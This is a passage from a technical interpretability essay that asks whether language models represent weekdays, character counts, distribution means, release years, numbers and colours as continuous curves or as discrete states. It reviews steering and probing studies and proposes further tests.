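Here $m$ is the overall average, $t_c$ is the shift that a context gives to all seven days, $s_d$ is the usual position of the day, and $e_{c,d}$ is whatever depends on the combination of the two. If we define the last two terms so that each averages zero over the seven days, the average of the seven versions is $m + t_c$. Subtracting it leaves

$$s_d + e_{c,d}$$

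This method removes the shared shift, but if phrases like "late on" rotated the ring, it would preserve the rotation. As with the hypothetical effect of 11 p.m., rotating the ring moves its seven days in directions that cancel in the average, so the rotation is part of $e_{c,d}$.

After the subtraction, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. Measured by squared distance, about 87% of the original scatter came from the context shifting all seven days together. Even if all of the remaining scatter came from rotation, a typical rotation would be 0.23 radians, or 13°, about halfway from a day to the middle of an arc. The typical rotation must actually be smaller, because some of the scatter is towards or away from the centre.

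They plotted the seven versions of four excerpts with especially large shifts. One excerpt gives business hours, "between 9am and 5pm", just before the day. In all four, the context moved and resized the whole ring but largely preserved its orientation.

Subtracting the shared shift seems justified, even though the later layers of the model receive the activation with the shift still in it, and many of these activations lie over the arcs. With the shift included, the same point in the plane can belong to a Monday in one context and a Tuesday in another, so the point has no fixed meaning as a value between the two. The shift also does little to obscure the day. From the earliest layers, Gupta and colleagues could identify the day almost perfectly from the activation at its token.

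A smaller problem is that only one of the seven versions is natural text. The others come from swapping the final word, so most of the points in the seven clean clusters represent altered sentences. The subtraction needs all seven versions, but one could then plot only the original excerpts to check whether they are more likely than the altered ones to lie between the clusters.

### Text that the search left out

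The main weakness of the search is that every excerpt ends in one of the same seven weekday tokens. Each token has a fixed embedding, so we would expect seven clusters whether the words name separate things or points on a scale. The result does show that the preceding text doesn't move a day out of its cluster. But it can't show that no text lands between the days, because the search included only excerpts that end in the name of a day.

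The filter also misses "weekend", which lies between Saturday and Sunday on the ring in Mistral 7B. Excerpts ending in "weekend" would be missing from the main sample and usually from the controls, which end in other capitalised words. "Weekend" is another anchor and doesn't prove a continuum, but a test of whether the arcs are empty should include it, along with words such as "midweek".

In English, the time usually comes after the day, as in "Monday night" or "Monday at 11 p.m.", so the activation at "Monday" can't reflect it. The search ended every excerpt at the day, so it left out the most common ways of referring to late Monday. Reading the activation at the end of the whole phrase, such as at "night" in "Monday night", would include them.

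The most informative positions would be where the model has to infer the day. The token "Monday" already identifies the day, but in "two days after the Sunday service" the model has to work it out, and nothing in the wording forces the result towards one of seven starting points. But the ring is hard to study away from the day names. Gupta and colleagues followed it through the tokens after the weekday and found that its radius shrinks to about a tenth. At most of these positions, they could identify the day barely better than by guessing. If context scattered the activations there by as much as the 0.23 radii that remained at the weekday, the scatter would be more than twice the radius of the smaller ring, and it would be impossible to tell a curve around the ring from a line out from its centre.

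One position, the last token of Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions in layer 28, does combine an inferred day with a full-sized ring. The output there is also graded. When the answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. But Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the activations for each answer before fitting their curve, and averaging can hide individual activations that fall between two days or create a point where there were none. Plotting the 49 activations separately would show whether they lie on the arcs when the model splits its probability between neighbouring days.

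The web excerpts could provide a much larger test of the same kind. One of them ends with a spokesperson who "told reporters on" Tuesday. At "on", the model has to predict the day, but the context usually doesn't determine which one, so the probability is spread over several days without steering or special wording. Reading the activation one token before the weekday in all 49,678 excerpts would show where activations lie when the next word is uncertain in ordinary text. If excerpts that split the probability between two neighbouring days landed on the arc between them, ordinary text would occupy the arcs of the late ring, though as mixtures of two possible outputs and not as times of day.

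## Counts, years and probabilities as graded concepts

Because there are only seven weekdays and each has its own token, a model could represent them as separate states. Researchers have also found curves for concepts with far more values, including the number of characters in a line of text, the mean of a probability distribution, the release year of a song, and whole numbers. Some of these values have no token of their own, and the model has to infer them from many earlier tokens.

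A concept can have many values without being continuous. A line of text can't contain 42.5 characters, for example. But the difference matters less when the values are close together. If the activations for one value scatter further than the distance to the next value, neighbouring values overlap and ordinary text produces activations all along the curve. For weekdays, by contrast, the scatter was only about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring days after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that all seven days share.

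### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often break lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. These numbers aren't written in the text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks.

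"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" rewraps prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters and averages Claude 3.5 Haiku's layer 2 activations for each count of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in three dimensions, and six principal components capture 95% of the variance among them. Linear regression predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the averages lie on a curve. On a straight line, 150 positions would either be too close together to tell apart or need a huge range of activation sizes. A curve that bends through several dimensions avoids both problems.

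The shape of the curve is not evidence that it is continuous. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced its ripples by taking separate vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, and projecting them into five dimensions. The same mathematics turned seven separate items into a heptagon.

Classifiers trained to identify the character count from an activation had a typical error of 5 characters. The activations for 42 characters therefore seem to overlap with those for 40 or 45, leaving no gap between 42 and 43. Some of the error may come from the classifiers, but the error would have to be a small fraction of 5 characters for the counts to form separate clusters.

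The way the model computes the count also makes separate clusters unlikely. Several attention heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at roughly four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Their outputs add up to a position on the curve, and heads in the next layer refine it. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97. Each head's output is a weighted average, so the sum can fall between whole numbers as easily as at them.

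To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the subspace containing it from an early layer. This made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They then edited the model's character count for a line of 42 characters that had no room left for the next word, "aluminum". As in the weekday edit, they subtracted the average activation for the current count and added the average for another, at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Editing only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

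Every target was the average for a whole count, so the experiment never put the model between two counts. This hardly matters, because the steps between counts are much smaller than the model's errors. The readout also has a threshold, because the word either fits or doesn't, so the output should switch quickly near one count even if the model represents the count as continuous.

Later layers seem to treat the count as a quantity. One attention head transforms the curves for the current count and the line width so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then responds when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads give a fine-grained estimate of the characters remaining. A single linear map can produce this alignment because it slides the whole curve along itself. The same map would also work on 150 separate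 points, so the argument that the curve is filled in between counts still depends on the overlap between them.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that later studies found helical counting curves in open-weight models and a similar mechanism in a countdown task, so the result is probably not unique to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues started with a dictionary of features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, rather than with the curve. They found ten features in it that respond to the character count. Each responds over a limited range, and the ranges overlap and widen at higher counts. At the last word of the "aluminum" example, two features were active, one for about 35 to 55 characters and the other for about 45 to 65.

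They treat the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The count can be described either by which features are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve. When they rebuilt the average activations from the ten features alone, the result followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

Ten features could easily be mistaken for ten states. To see why they need not be, take a perfect circle and ten unit vectors $d_0, \dots, d_9$ spaced 36° apart around it. The point at an angle $\varphi$ beyond $d_0$, on the way to $d_1$, is exactly

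$$x = \frac{\sin(36^\circ - \varphi)}{\sin 36^\circ}\, d_0 + \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin 36^\circ}\, d_1$$

As $\varphi$ goes from 0° to 36°, the first coefficient falls smoothly from 1 to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 1. At most two features are active at any point, and their relative strengths give the exact position. The circle is continuous, but its description has ten parts because the dictionary has ten entries. Recording only the strongest feature would divide the circle into ten wedges, much as recording only the top token divides the weekday ring into seven.

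*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. In capture, the same small group of features reconstructs every point, and the group needs no more features than the number of dimensions the curve spans. In shattering, different stretches of the curve use almost entirely different features. In dilution, the sets of features used for different stretches overlap, but the autoencoder spreads the curve over many redundant features, so no small group can reconstruct the whole curve.

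Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which every shape was continuous by construction, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it could use about four features at once. Allowing fewer caused shattering, and allowing more caused dilution. Changing this one training setting could break a continuous shape into pieces, so the pieces are not evidence of discrete states.

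Real autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B were in the dilution regime. On the curve for years, some features responded to particular decades and others to a particular last digit, so they became active every ten years. In the space around the weekday ring, different features were strongest near different days. This pattern resembles the seven spokes of Gupta and colleagues, but a continuous ring could also produce it. Some types of autoencoder separated the days by angle and others by straight boundaries, which suggests that the borders between days are partly an artifact of the autoencoder.

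Two features that are never active together can still belong to the same continuous curve, because distant stretches of a curve exclude each other. For example, a line of text can't contain both 20 and 120 characters, so a negative link between the features for those counts is to be expected and is not evidence of separate states. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which features occur together and used strong links, positive or negative, to find features that belong to the same curve.

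The model distinguishes counts within a feature's range, since the ranges are 20 or more characters wide while the typical error is 5. A range therefore can't be a single state in which the exact count is lost. Gurnee and colleagues did find count features with very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, which might seem to favour ten real states. They suggest that the start of the line acts as a natural anchor for the features.

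Researchers can still use features to help test whether text fills a curve by looking at individual activations. One feature would dominate most activations if the states were separate, whereas two neighbouring features would appear in every ratio if the curve were filled.

### Beliefs about a distribution

Probabilities vary by degree, so a model's beliefs are a natural place to look for a continuum. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. An observer who can't see the current state can still assign each state a probability and update these beliefs after every token. For the process they studied, the possible beliefs form a fractal, and a linear projection of the residual stream closely matched it.

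A representation can be something other than a smooth curve or a few points. In this example, the hidden states are discrete and beliefs about them vary by degree, but the sequences produce only a fractal subset of the possible beliefs. A smooth surface fitted through that subset would include beliefs that the data never produces.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues studied a simpler kind of belief in a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B. They gave it long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers read the activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. These activations traced one curve as $\mu$ varied from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and another as $\sigma$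 varied from 20 to 200. Models from the Llama, OLMo and LFM families had similar curves.

The mean is continuous here, because a researcher can generate a prompt with a mean of 512.5 as easily as one with a mean of 500. The gaps between the nine measured means come from the design of the experiment. Classifiers could tell the nine means apart with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last, but this shows only that steps of 50 are large compared with the scatter, not that the means are separate states.

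Each classifier has a direction in activation space for each mean. Sarfati and colleagues also predicted the direction for a mean of 350 by interpolating between the directions for 300 and 400. The prediction resembled the real direction far more than random vectors would. One could repeat this test at 325, 312.5 and so on, using real prompts to check each prediction, which isn't possible with weekdays.

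Another experiment tracked how the activations move when the model changes its estimate. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the list switched to numbers with a mean of 700. The output's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An ideal observer who assumed a single unchanging distribution would estimate a mean of only about 392 after 300 new numbers, so the model was not simply averaging the whole list.

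During the switch, the activations passed through a region of high uncertainty instead of following the curve of means at a constant spread. This makes sense because a list that is half around 300 and half around 700 has a standard deviation of about 224, not 100. So even if a path that keeps the spread at 100 passes only through meaningful points, the model may not take that path on its own.

For steering, they edited last-layer activations to move the output mean from 300 towards 700. Along the straight line, the output was much too spread out by the time its mean reached 500. Along the fitted curve, it stayed close to a normal distribution with the original spread. But the curve passes through the measured average for 500, so comparing the two at 500 sets an anchor of the curve against the midpoint of a line. The stretches between anchors are a more relevant test.

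It is less obvious than it seems why the straight line fails. If the last layer's activations determined the logits linearly and the outputs were exactly normal, the midpoint would multiply the two distributions and take the square root:

$$\sqrt{e^{-(y-300)^2/2\sigma^2}\; e^{-(y-700)^2/2\sigma^2}} \;\propto\; e^{-(y-500)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

That is exactly the target distribution, with no extra spread. The failure must come from the normalisation before the logits or from outputs that are not exactly normal. For example, the model may give numbers far from the mean more probability than a normal distribution does. So this path's curvature may partly reflect details of the output stage, not only the model's belief about the mean.

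Sarfati and colleagues also fitted one spline for the mean and one for the standard deviation, then added the two effects to predict the activations for other combinations. The predictions missed the measured averages, so an interpolated surface can be in the wrong place even for a continuous concept. They could detect the error because they could measure activations for those combinations using real prompts.

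### The release years of songs, films and books

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for a curve representing time in Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Each input gave a creator and title, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", but no date, so the model had to supply the value itself, as with character counts.

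The method differs from fitting a spline through averages. It searches for smooth functions $f_k$ of the release date $z$ that a linear function of the activation can predict, then finds the direction $u_k$ that goes with each one. The curve is

$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

Half of the works, an average of about 210 per year, were used to fit the curve, so data support it along its whole length. The functions could also contain sharp steps, although a penalty discouraged steps without good evidence in the data.

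However, individual works scatter widely around the curve. After Modell rotated the five main functions to make them easier to interpret, linear predictions explained only 34% to 44% of the functions' variance in held-out works. Works from neighbouring years must therefore overlap heavily, as neighbouring character counts do. The rotated functions roughly picked out separate decades, but the rotation is designed to find functions that are close to zero most of the time. Like the features of an autoencoder, these decades are a convenient way to divide the curve, but they aren't evidence that the model has seven states for time.

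For steering, Modell took 1,400 works from the held-out half and asked the model for their release years. The edit added a multiple of a point on the curve to the activation at the end of the title:

$$x \;\to\; x + 100\,\hat\phi(z)$$

Modell tried this in each of the 32 layers, with target years from 1950 to 2020, and measured the probability that the model's answer was within two years of the target. The edit worked best around layers 8 and 14, became much weaker after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Plots of the answers against the targets show diagonal bands, so the answers followed the target to some extent. The results varied considerably between target years, and shifting a work towards the 1950s made the model less likely to give any year.

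The experiment shows that the model uses this information when it recalls a date, but it is weak evidence about points on the curve because it tests a set of directions. By the paper's definition, $\hat\phi(z)$ is about as large as the typical shift in activation for works from year $z$. Adding 100 times that amount moves the activation far beyond the curve and leaves the work's original year in place.

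Sudden jumps in the model's answers would be hard to interpret because Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time. Moving from 1979 to 1980 changes two digits, compared with one from 1978 to 1979. Even if the model's estimate of the year were continuous, its answers could jump at the start of each decade.

### The helix of whole numbers

Whole numbers are closer to the weekdays, since in many models each small number has its own token. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a weighted combination of a straight line and four circles:

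$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, and a line combined with several circles is called a generalised helix. Position on the circle with period 10 gives a number's last digit, and position on the circle with period 2 gives whether it is odd or even.

To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum, such as $a' + b$, and replaced the activation for $a'$ with the fitted point for $a$. They then measured how much the logit of the correct answer to $a + b$ rose. The real activation for $a$ raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the same number of principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix did worse than principal components on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it probably leaves out some of the information about numbers in the model's activations.

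They also report continuity, because numbers left out of the fit still landed in the right place on the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect on the answers, so the formula is not so flexible that it fits any ordering. But the numbers they left out were also whole numbers, so the test shows a regular pattern across whole numbers and gives little evidence about values between 3 and 4.

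The fit can't determine the path between whole numbers, even in principle. For $T = 2$, the sine is zero at every whole number, so changing its weight would change the path between the numbers but not the fit. The other circles are ambiguous as well. At every whole number, a circle with period $10/9$ passes through the same point as one with period 10, but going from 3 to 4 means turning by 324° on the first and by 36° in the opposite direction on the second. The longer period is simpler, but a fit to whole numbers can't show that the model uses it.

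In GPT-J, the main component of the activations also jumps sharply at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. A representation based on written digits would explain this jump better than a continuous scale of quantity would.

Later work also finds the periodic pattern, but models that share it can differ in how easily their numbers can be read out. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds similar wave patterns in nearly all the models and settings it examined. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also reports that the periodic structure is universal, but finds that the numbers become linearly separable only with certain training data, architectures, tokenizers and optimisers.

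*Close enough?* (2026) cites evidence that models calculate digit by digit even when a three-digit number such as 347 is a single token. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers on circles with short periods. A procedure for whole digits doesn't require a point between 3 and 4. A model that reads 3.5 must represent it somehow, but 3.5 takes several tokens, and its activation may be far from the helix for single-token numbers.

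### Colour, temperature and the missing tests

Bhalla and colleagues also plotted curves for temperature, age and colour in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They steered between the average activations for different values and found that the outputs changed smoothly, for example when the model described a temperature in words or named the colour for a hex code (six characters that specify a colour on a computer). These concepts vary continuously in the world, but, as with the weekdays, smooth outputs don't show that the model represents them continuously. In a footnote, they admit that calling such shapes manifolds is "partly hope".

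The table sets these studies beside the weekday experiments of Gupta and colleagues.

| Concept | Do inputs reach the gaps between measured values? | Edits to activations | Sensitivity along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Tested with several kinds of text, no clear case | Points on the arcs, early and late layers | Measured, lowest at the seven days |
| Character counts | Probably, since errors are larger than the gaps | Averages for whole counts, early layers | Not measured |
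| Mean of a normal distribution | One interpolation test, at 350 | Straight and curved paths, last layer | Not measured |
| Release years | Works from the whole period, but no search for gaps | Large pushes towards each year, all layers | Not measured |
| Whole numbers | Tested only with other whole numbers | Fitted points for whole numbers | Not measured |
| Temperature and colour | Not tested | Paths between averages, layer 19 | Not measured |

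Colour would be a good concept for running all three tests on one model. Colour names provide anchors, as the weekday names do, while hex codes specify any shade between them. The code FFC000, for example, is halfway between a standard orange and yellow. Researchers could check whether the activation for this code lies between the activations for the two names. They could then check whether sensitivity is lowest at the named colours or stays level across the unnamed shades.
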